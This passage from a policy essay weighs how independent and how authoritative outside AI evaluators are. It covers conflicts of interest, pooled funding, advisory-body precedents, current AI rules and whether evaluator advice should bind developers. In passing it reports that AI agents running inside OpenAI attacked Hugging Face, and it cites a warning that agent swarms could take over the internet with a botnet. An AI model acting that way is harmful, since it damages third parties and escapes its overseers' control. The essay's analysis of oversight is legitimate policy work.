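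Nonprofit evaluators differ on whether to take AI companies' money. Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay a market rate, arguing that a healthy evaluation industry needs proper fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo refuses work whose pay depends on the result and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from any evaluation of that company. METR refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It can afford to be this strict because it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

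Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets it accept money from developers, including fees for evaluations. Transluce received none directly from them in 2025 and, as of the policy's last update, had done no paid evaluations. However, the policy discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. An organisation that gets more than a third of its income from people at two companies has an obvious reason to avoid offending those donors, even though they have no formal control over the research and may sincerely want tougher scrutiny of their own employers. Publishing the percentages at least lets readers judge this for themselves.

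None of these arrangements removes the evaluator's need for access. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to test the next closed model before its release. For an evaluator whose reputation depends on testing the newest systems, losing that permission could be worse than losing a fee. That risk may not make the evaluator hide a dangerous result, but it could well make it more cautious about advising against release when a result is ambiguous.

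### Friends, former colleagues and ideology

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would treat such ties as disqualifying. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

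Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence because AI companies give it free model access, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars. According to the essay, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation, which gave METR $10 million. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR but acknowledges having no proof.

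Two of Gyges's other objections have little to do with bias and would apply even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, far too few to watch a company with thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The social ties are real, but the claim that they prevent any meaningful check is overstated. In May 2026 METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support a conclusion about catastrophic risk, and in August it objected to the company's description of how fast its research was accelerating. A captive evaluator would probably have done neither. But both were criticisms of documents. METR has not yet publicly advised Anthropic against a release that would have been expensive to delay, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave in that situation.

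Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, describes a similar concern about METR's investigation of OpenAI. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also argue more broadly that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. This is a good argument for employing such people somewhere in the process, but a weaker one for letting them evaluate their friends' work, because an evaluator could recruit staff from one company and assign them to another.

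Some critics object to evaluators' beliefs instead. Curi reports that these critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. If those beliefs affected the advice, they would presumably make an evaluator too ready to warn, which is the opposite of the bias that friendship with a developer's staff would create. An evaluator could have both biases, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

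People who worry about catastrophic AI risk are more likely to spend their careers testing for it, just as people who worry about infection are more likely to become epidemiologists. Excluding them would remove much of the expertise without producing neutrality, because a belief that the risks are exaggerated is an ideological commitment too. The suggested alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would have a commercial reason to object to almost any release, and for that reason its approval would be very reassuring.

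### Rules for independence and a different source of money

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the same day as the Accenture announcement. The signatories ask that embedded evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They say a frontier AI company should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or reward them based on what they find. They also ask developers to bring in several organisations with different expertise and protect them from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report.

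Under these conditions, a developer may pay its evaluator if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Accenture could therefore satisfy the rule on payment, but its large deployment of Claude Code looks like the kind of other business the letter rules out.

The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose when a competitor owns part of them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman also finds the rules on family and friends too weak, and notes that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

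Most of these gaps look fixable. A standard could require a waiting period of, say, two years before someone evaluates a former employer or takes a job with a company they have evaluated. Bak-Coleman's remaining objection, that evaluators may soften a report to protect their future access, is harder to address with disclosure rules because every evaluator of closed models has the same incentive. Addressing it would require changing who chooses the evaluators.

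Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or computing use, and an independent body would assign and pay the evaluators. Developers could then no longer reward lenient evaluators with more work or punish strict ones. Public funding could do the same. METR, for example, has already received funding from the UK AI Security Institute and does contract work for the European AI Office.

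The best evidence for such a system comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accuracy. The auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

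The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. Rechecking may have been essential, and remeasuring the smoke from a chimney is much easier than rechecking a judgement that a model is safe. A pool for AI evaluators would probably need some equivalent to rechecking, such as testing whether evaluators find and report dangers planted in models.

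Whoever runs the pool would also gain the power to choose the evaluators. Public officials chose ACIP's members, and that did not protect the committee from a secretary who wanted different advisers. Some White House officials regard the existing evaluators as too close to the leading developers, so a government fund might exclude the most experienced evaluators, rightly or wrongly. Fixed terms, several appointing bodies and random assignment among qualified evaluators would make it harder for any one official to control the advice.

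### How much to discount a biased adviser

A conflicted adviser's bias towards one answer makes the opposite answer more informative, so it would be a mistake to give the adviser's opinion half the usual weight regardless of what it is.

An evaluator that is reluctant to warn might warn against 40% of unsafe models and 2% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.4/0.02 = 20. Of 1,000 models with a 5% prior probability of being unsafe, 50 are unsafe, and the evaluator warns against 20 of those and 19 of the 950 safe ones. A model it warns against is therefore unsafe in 20 of 39 cases, or about 51% of the time. It passes the other 961 models, of which 30, or about 3%, are unsafe.

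The table compares it with the evaluator from the earlier example and with one that warns too readily. The last column uses the earlier losses of 10 for releasing an unsafe model and 1 for holding back a safe one, and assumes that the developer always follows the advice.

| Evaluator | Advises against unsafe models | Advises against safe models | Chance unsafe after a warning | Chance unsafe after approval | Loss per 1,000 models |
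|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% | 195 |
| Reluctant to warn | 40% | 2% | 51% | 3.1% | 319 |
| Eager to warn | 95% | 40% | 11% | 0.4% | 405 |

Releasing every model without advice would result in a loss of 500, so both biased evaluators are still worth listening to. The reluctant one does harm by passing 30 unsafe models. Its warnings deserve more weight than those of the evaluator in the earlier example, and a developer that has chosen, paid or befriended its evaluator has especially little excuse for ignoring a warning. This applies to Apollo's advice on the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, since Anthropic had hired Apollo.

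The ranking changes if an unsafe release causes a loss of 100. The release threshold then falls to about 1%, and approval from the reluctant evaluator, or even from the one in the earlier example, leaves too much risk to launch. Only the eager evaluator's approval brings the risk low enough. So a developer that fears a catastrophe might get more use from an evaluator whose ideology it dislikes than from one it agrees with.

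Nobody knows an evaluator's exact error rates. Someone who thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be the reluctant one or the one in the earlier example can average the two evaluators' rates. The evaluator would then object to 60% of unsafe models and 6% of safe ones, so the risk would be about 34% after a warning and 2.2% after approval. Compared with the earlier example, suspecting reluctance makes a warning slightly stronger evidence of danger and nearly doubles the risk that remains after approval.

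This reasoning assumes that the reluctant evaluator still warns mainly about unsafe models. An evaluator that warned at random, or only about the products of companies it disliked, would deserve little weight either way. The discount also matters less when the developer's own staff can reproduce a finding, since the evaluator's ties then make no difference. However, reproducing findings doesn't make up for tests that a friendly evaluator chose not to run.

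## Forms of authority between an opinion and a veto

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest and a good record may still have little influence if the developer can ignore its recommendations without consequence. Governments have found several ways to give outside advice more force. The table ranks five of them by strength.

| Grade | Institution | What the decision-maker must do with a recommendation |
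|---|---|---|
| Free advice | FDA advisory committees | Nothing |
| Advice with a duty to give reasons | Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, US | Explain any important departure |
| Advice that is nearly always adopted | European Medicines Agency | Explain any departure, though departures are rare |
| Advice that binds under conditions | Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, England | Carry it out if it meets five conditions |
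| Veto | Certification bodies for medical devices, EU | Obey it |

Rules also differ on whether the decision-maker has to ask for advice. American law requires consultation on air quality, but the FDA can usually skip its committees. The English rule binds the government only on questions a minister has chosen to ask.

These forms of authority differ mainly in the penalty for going against the advice, which ranges from zero for an opinion to infinite for a veto. In the earlier example, with losses of 10 for releasing an unsafe model and 1 for holding back a safe one, the developer would release if the probability that the model was unsafe was below about 9%. If releasing against advice adds a loss of 0.2 in work and embarrassment, an objection lowers that threshold to about 7%. If it adds a loss of 1, the developer will obey every objection, however unlikely the danger.

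A higher cost doesn't always lead to better decisions. In the earlier case where an objection raised the risk only to about 4%, the developer was right to release. An extra cost of 0.6 would make it hold back that model too.

### Free advice

FDA regulations give the commissioner "sole discretion" over any matter an advisory committee has considered. According to Daval and Kesselheim, the agency began consulting outsiders in the 1960s because it lacked the expertise to judge drugs itself, and continued after it had acquired that expertise. It does not routinely explain how it used their advice. When it approved aducanumab, it published a short response to some of the committee's points, but when it refuses a product, it does not respond to the committee at all. The agency still acts in line with most committee votes, so the agreement rate can be high without a legal duty to follow the advice.

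The FDA must give a reason when it approves a new drug without consulting an advisory committee. In January 2023 it gave accelerated approval to lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, and explained in one sentence that it had not consulted a committee because the drug raised no new or unexpected safety or efficacy issues for its class. The only drug already approved in that class was aducanumab, which the FDA's advisers had opposed. A duty to explain has little force if a one-sentence explanation like this can satisfy it. After some public criticism, the FDA did convene a committee that June, before deciding whether to give lecanemab full approval.

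### A duty to give reasons

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on ozone, fine particles and other common air pollutants, and must review the limits every five years. Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in 1977 to advise on them. The head of the EPA appoints its members, who come largely from universities and private research institutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* (2008).

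The Clean Air Act section *Administrative proceedings and judicial review* (U.S. Code, 2015) requires the EPA to summarise CASAC's recommendations when it proposes a limit, and to explain why if the proposal "differs in any important respect" from them. The D.C. Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these limits, restated this duty in *Mississippi v. EPA*, a case about ozone.

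The EPA has to give its explanation with the proposal, while the public can still comment. It must respond to the significant comments when it issues the final rule, and it cannot base that rule on data it has left out of the public file. A similar rule for AI would be demanding, because a developer that released a model against an evaluator's advice could not justify the release with evidence it had redacted from the evaluator's report.

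CASAC also gives advice specific enough for others to see when the EPA departs from it. In the review that ended in 2008, CASAC recommended an ozone limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, and the EPA chose 0.075. If an AI evaluator only lists concerns, the developer can say it took them into account. Most evaluators don't advise on release, so a duty to explain departures from their advice would rarely apply unless they also started making specific recommendations.

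There is no agreement rate for CASAC. Daval and Kesselheim write that the EPA frequently accepts its advice, but they know of no count of the exceptions. The exceptions include some of the agency's most prominent decisions. In *Chairman Waxman Requests Explanation for EPA's Decision to Ignore Scientific Experts* (2008), Henry Waxman, who chaired a House committee, complained that the EPA had set limits for both particles and ozone contrary to CASAC's recommendations. The two decisions came within 18 months of each other. The duty to give reasons did not stop the EPA from overruling its advisers in these cases, though it may have discouraged the agency from doing so in others, which nobody can observe.

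An organisation can also require itself to give reasons for rejecting advice. Under CDC guidance, a director who disagrees with ACIP, the agency's vaccine committee, should send it a memo with reasons. The committee can then revise its advice or defend it. If they still disagree, the agency should publish a notice of the director's view and allow 30 days for public comment. The procedure is sensible, but the guidance is not binding. When the director went beyond ACIP's advice on COVID-19 boosters in 2021, Daval and Kesselheim searched the Federal Register and found no such notice. AI developers' safety frameworks are not binding either.

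### Advice that is nearly always adopted

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new drugs for the European Union, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to authorise them. Article 10 of Regulation 726/2004 gives the Commission 15 days after the EMA's opinion to draft its decision. If the draft departs from the opinion, the Commission must attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences", a legal duty similar to the EPA's. An amended text on EU Monitor keeps that duty. The draft also goes to a committee of the member states.

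So the third grade differs from the second more in practice than in law. The clearest published numbers are for orphan status, which gives companies incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases but does not allow them to sell those drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Orphan Medicinal Product Designation Overview 2020-2025* counts 3,195 favourable opinions and 3,175 designations by the Commission from 2000 through 2025. If every designation followed a favourable opinion, the Commission adopted 99.4% of those opinions, and some of the other 20 may have been waiting for a decision.

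The same table lists only 40 refusals but 1,375 withdrawals (29% of all applications). Many companies presumably withdrew because they expected an unfavourable opinion. An adviser whose opinion is nearly always decisive can therefore lead applicants to withdraw without issuing an unfavourable one. A count of opinions and decisions will miss most of that influence.

Orphan status is a minor decision, and the same table has no comparable count for authorisations to sell a drug. But when the Commission refused to authorise Orphacol in 2012, a trade columnist called the refusal unprecedented. Orphacol treats a liver disease that affected fewer than 100 people in the EU and kills children who go untreated. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Who's Really in Charge of European Drug Registration?* (2013), the EMA's experts unanimously backed the drug in 2010 and did so again in April 2011,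 after the Commission asked them to reconsider.

The Commission still considered the evidence incomplete and drafted a refusal. Two committees of member states rejected the draft. The Commission reworded it and submitted it to another meeting, held on a public holiday with some members absent. This time no majority was large enough to block it, and the Commission issued the formal refusal two weeks later. Pink Sheet's *Orphacol ruling a blow for European Commission, but brings some legal clarity* reports that the EU's General Court annulled the refusal. García Molyneux (2013), in *Orphacol*, dates the judgment to 4 July 2013. By then, the Commission had spent two years arguing over its decision to overrule the EMA.

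The Commission has the easier option of asking the experts to reconsider, as it did in 2024 with Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EMA's committee had twice advised against renewing the drug's authorisation, and the Commission sent the case back instead of adopting that advice (Fierce Pharma's *3rd time's the charm?* (2024)). The committee considered additional information and came to the same conclusion, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Translarna*. The Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025.

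The European Commission also asked the European Medicines Agency whether its favourable opinion of November 2024 on lecanemab needed updating, because new safety information had appeared since. The agency replied in February 2025 that it did not (European Medicines Agency, 2025). The Commission authorised the drug in April (Eckford, 2025, *European Commission Alzheimer's drug approval marks advancement for EU patients*).

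The committee kept its view in all three cases, so these requests gave the Commission no way to avoid the advice. They did let the Commission raise new evidence before deciding.

The Commission probably defers so much because it has little scientific expertise of its own. The EPA, the FDA and AI developers all have in-house experts, who give them the confidence and the material to disagree with an outside adviser. If AI developers had the same legal duty as the Commission, they would probably act as the EPA does and depart from advice when the decision mattered most to them.

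### Advice that binds under conditions

The UK's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) dates from 1963, and for most of its history ministers could ignore it. Since April 2009, the health secretary has had to carry out some of its recommendations in England. UK Government's *The Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009* (2009) sets five conditions. The recommendation must:

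- concern a new national vaccination programme or a change to an existing one
- come from the full committee, not a subcommittee
- answer a question that the health secretary referred to it
- rest on an assessment that shows the vaccine to be cost-effective
- have nothing to do with vaccination for travel or work

The health secretary must then arrange for the recommendation to take effect "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty ends if the committee withdraws the recommendation. In an accompanying memorandum, the UK Government (2009) says the duty gives individuals a legally enforceable right to the vaccine. Everything else the committee decides is "merely advisory", according to *The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination*.

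Two of the conditions leave the government with a good deal of control. A minister who doesn't want a binding answer can avoid referring the question. And because the vaccine must be cost-effective, someone has to set in advance how much money a given health gain is worth, so the committee doesn't have to decide on its own what the public should pay for. AI has no agreed equivalent of that threshold, so an evaluator whose advice bound a developer would also be deciding how much risk the public should accept, unless a law or a safety framework had already set the limit.

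The duty can oblige ministers to provide a vaccine that the committee recommends, but it does not stop them from offering one that the committee has not recommended. In September 2021 the JCVI declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it thought the health benefit only marginally exceeded the risk. It suggested that ministers consult the UK's chief medical officers about wider effects such as missed schooling. The officers supported vaccination, and the government went ahead. A safety rule for AI would instead need to give force to advice against a release.

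No published count appears to show how many JCVI recommendations have met all five conditions, or how quickly ministers carried them out.

### A full veto

A company cannot legally sell a pacemaker or a hip implant in the EU without a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such products. The notified body makes the decision itself, so there is no agreement rate to calculate between its recommendation and the decision.

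The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest that worries critics of AI evaluation. Article 53 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation partly addresses this by barring a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. The manufacturer must also disclose, when it applies, any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision. If the developer in the earlier example had obeyed these rules, it could not have approached three evaluators and published only the favourable report.

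A veto also requires someone to decide who is qualified to hold it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a separate body to oversee them. They modelled that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms and can bar them from auditing. They also want audit findings to expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. Expiry would matter for a veto because a developer could change a model within days of an evaluator approving it.

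### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given an outside body, the Oversight Board, more authority over individual posts than over policy. The board, which began taking cases in 2020, reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes. Meta has promised to respond to those recommendations publicly within 60 days, but it may decline them.

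The board reported in December 2025 that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That is a high share for nonbinding advice, and the public response probably helps. But the figure is the board's own count, in which a small clarification of a rule and an expensive change to how Meta moderates posts count equally. Some recommendations may also have matched what the company already planned.

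The count leaves out decisions on which Meta never sought advice. In January 2025 the company announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. Meta had accepted binding rulings on single posts, where losing does it very little harm, and kept control of the policies that affect billions of posts. An AI developer could similarly let an evaluator's findings determine whether it fixes a particular fault, while keeping the release decision for itself.

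### Where AI stands in December 2026

Several rules and pledges now cover outside review of AI companies' work. Some require a developer to bring in an outside reviewer, but none of those in force requires it to follow the reviewer's recommendations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on testing before release. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code exempts a model that is as safe as one already assessed, and a developer that has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Signatories send the evaluators' available reports to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, but they do not have to explain why they released a model against an evaluator's advice.

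Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before each release, so the company makes the first decision. An evaluator's report may still influence that decision, because the company knows that an authority with the power to act on the report will see it.

The American state laws in force rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far they involved outside evaluators, though a developer could comply by reporting that it had involved none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published frameworks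 and reports of safety incidents, and does not require an outside test either.

Illinois goes further in SB 315. Charnock and colleagues quote two of its provisions. One closely follows California's provision on describing the use of third parties. The other requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law, starting in 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer had broken its own rules, but perhaps only months after it released the model concerned. The developer chooses the auditor, who will not have advised on the release.

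At the White House on 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that President Trump now prefers to AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
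- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify

The accord's promise to fix problems is stronger than any state-law provision on an evaluator's findings. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to possible future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". Under the accord, the external evaluator assesses the controls, so a company could keep every promise in it without asking anyone whether to release a particular model.

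Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

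| Rule or proposal | Must the developer seek outside review? | Must it explain releasing a model against advice? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions | No, but the AI Office sees available reports | The developer, or the Commission under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | No, but it must disclose what it did | No | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | The developer |
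| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | No | The developer |
| White House Accord | Yes, as a voluntary pledge | No, but a board committee sees the findings | The developer |
| MONITOR Act, proposed | Yes, government approval | The state decides | The state |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Government evaluations | The state decides | The state |
| SAFE AI Act, proposed | Yes, government evaluators on site | The state decides | The state |

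Existing rules have made progress toward requiring developers to seek outside review, but almost none toward requiring them to respond to its recommendations. No AI rule yet matches the EPA's duty to explain important departures from its advisers' recommendations. The closest proposal, from Charnock and colleagues, is that developers publish which of an embedded evaluator's recommendations they will adopt. If developers also had to list the recommendations they were rejecting and give reasons, the evaluator would have about the second grade of authority.

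The federal bills would not create that form of authority. As Transformer describes them, they would create something like the FDA's own reviewers, who work for the agency that makes the decision. An independent evaluator such as METR could still publish its opinion, and the regulator could choose to consult it, as the FDA consults its advisory committees. The bills would therefore give the government a veto without necessarily giving an outside evaluator's recommendation more authority than it has now.

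Evaluators can also gain some authority by taking a dispute to someone else. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing an embedded evaluator's findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of that company's directors. If that failed too, the most serious concerns would go to the government. The recommendation remains non-binding at each step, but the person who hears it has less reason to want the launch. Going to the government would be most useful where a public authority could act on the complaint. The European Commission can do so in the EU, while in the United States that would depend on Congress passing something like the three bills.

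## Should an evaluator's recommendation bind the developer?

If recommendations were binding, a developer could not release a model that its evaluator had advised against. Few writers on AI evaluation in 2025 and 2026 want to give evaluators that power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies (including Anthropic, which Amodei runs) keep their safety commitments, and wants governments to help limit the pace of development. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, call evaluators' findings "evidence, not verdicts" and would let regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what consequences they should have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which regulators could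 eventually authorise high-risk models on the basis of independent tests. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) comes closest to a veto, proposing a review body with 30 days to approve a deployment, require changes or refuse it.

The argument for making an evaluator's recommendation binding has four premises: the developer gains from a release but bears only part of the harm, some harms cannot be undone, competition puts a developer that waits at a disadvantage, and developers will ignore non-binding advice when it matters most.

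### The developer bears only part of the harm

In the running example, an evaluator's objection raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 30%. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 10 and holding back a safe one causes a loss of 1, so someone who bore both losses in full would hold the model back if the chance that it was unsafe were above 9%. Suppose the developer bears only a fifth of the harm, because most of it falls on strangers who will never be compensated. The developer then loses only 2 from an unsafe release. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, the developer compares 2p with 1 − p, which are equal when p is 1/3. Its threshold is therefore 33%, so it releases the model at 30% despite the objection.

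The developer can fully believe the evaluator and still ignore its recommendations. Across 1,000 models, the developer would lose 115 by following the advice: 20 from the ten unsafe models the evaluator misses and 95 from the safe models it holds back. It would lose 100 by releasing everything. Society as a whole would lose 195 if the developer followed the advice and 500 if it released everything. Ignoring the evaluator therefore reduces the developer's loss by 15 and increases society's by 305.

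A developer that bore at least 24% of the harm would follow the evaluator's advice even if the evaluator had no veto. Stricter liability could therefore have the same effect as a veto, at least for harms the company could afford to pay for.

However, the developer also bears only part of the loss from delay, since most of what users lose when a good model arrives late never appears in its accounts. If the developer bears a fifth of the losses from both harm and delay, it compares 2p with 0.2(1 − p), and its threshold is back at 9%. The premise therefore holds only if the developer bears a larger share of the loss from delay than of the loss from harm. That is plausible when a rival's model is nearly as good, because the developer loses sales while its customers lose little, but it is less plausible for a model that can do something no other model can.

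### When a veto does more harm than good

A veto can make things worse even if the developer has bad incentives. The table keeps the 5% prior and an evaluator that objects to 80% of unsafe models, but varies how often the evaluator objects to safe models and how much is lost by holding one back. In every row, a developer that bears a fifth of the harm would release every model if it were free to choose.

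| Safe models the evaluator objects to | Cost of holding back a safe model | Loss per 1,000 models with a veto | Loss without a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 195 | 500 |
| 30% | 1 | 385 | 500 |
| 50% | 1 | 575 | 500 |
| 10% | 3 | 385 | 500 |
| 10% | 5 | 575 | 500 |

With a veto, the unsafe models the evaluator misses cause a loss of 100. False alarms add a loss of 950 times the false-alarm rate times the loss from holding back one safe model. The veto does more harm than good once the false-alarm rate times the loss per safe model held back exceeds about 0.42. It also does harm when unsafe models are rare, as in the earlier example with a 0.5% prior.

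Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of any AI evaluator, so people who agree about the developer's incentives can still reasonably disagree about a veto.

### Some harms cannot be undone

A developer can end a delay at any time, but it cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download. If it hosts the model itself, it can withdraw the model but cannot undo the damage already done. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

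Very large harms also weaken liability as an alternative to a veto. If an unsafe release caused a loss of 100 and the developer bore a fifth of it, the developer would stop at any risk above about 5% and so would follow the evaluator's advice. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If its own loss stays at 2 when the total harm is 100, it still releases at a 30% risk. The loss per 1,000 models is then 5,000, compared with 1,095 under a veto. The case for making recommendations binding is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary harms.

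Delay can do permanent harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Delaying a model that speeds up medical research by a month could lead to deaths, but only if the delay holds up the research itself and not just a product launch.

A veto on release would also not cover internal deployment, where some of the most severe risks may arise, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). For example, it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI. Extending the veto to internal deployment would close this gap but give an outside organisation control over much of a company's daily research.

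### Competition punishes the developer that waits

If evaluators object to two rivals' new models in the same month, a developer that waits alone loses customers to the other, so holding back a safe model still costs it 1. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and the cost might be only 0.5. Each developer's threshold is then 33% if its rival releases and 20% if its rival waits. At a 30% risk, each would hold its model back only if it could count on the other to do the same. A rule that bound both could therefore leave both better off, even by their own estimates.

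In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls the present race between a few unrestrained companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks companies can also start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Although Amodei is an interested party, his account is believable for practices such as publishing a risk report. But holding back a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice,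 and a rival gains from it immediately.

A binding rule removes the competitive disadvantage of waiting only if it covers every serious competitor. If a foreign developer can release while the others wait, the disadvantage returns. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The disadvantage is also a reason to adopt any common rule, whether or not it gives evaluators a veto. Companies could agree to wait for one another, for example, although Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

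### Developers can ignore advice when it matters most

Torchbearer Community's *evaluating ai capabilities* summarises an argument by its co-founder Gabriel Alfour that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the point more mildly, saying that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in real decisions.

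The best evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk and looked for a specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to each finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%). They also documented an effect on public policy for 40 of a larger set of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

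These figures do not show that developers ignored 86% of the warnings, because a company may fix a fault without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring within 24 hours of METR finding it during embedded work there. Most findings also aren't recommendations about release. Still, companies that regularly made expensive changes in response to evaluators would have good commercial reasons to say so more often.

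Alfour's claim is too strong as a general rule, because the FDA follows most of its advisory committees' votes even though it doesn't have to. But a developer, unlike the FDA, earns money from what it releases. If the harm falls mostly on other people, the developer is most likely to ignore the warnings that matter most to those people.

### What could go wrong if evaluators had a veto

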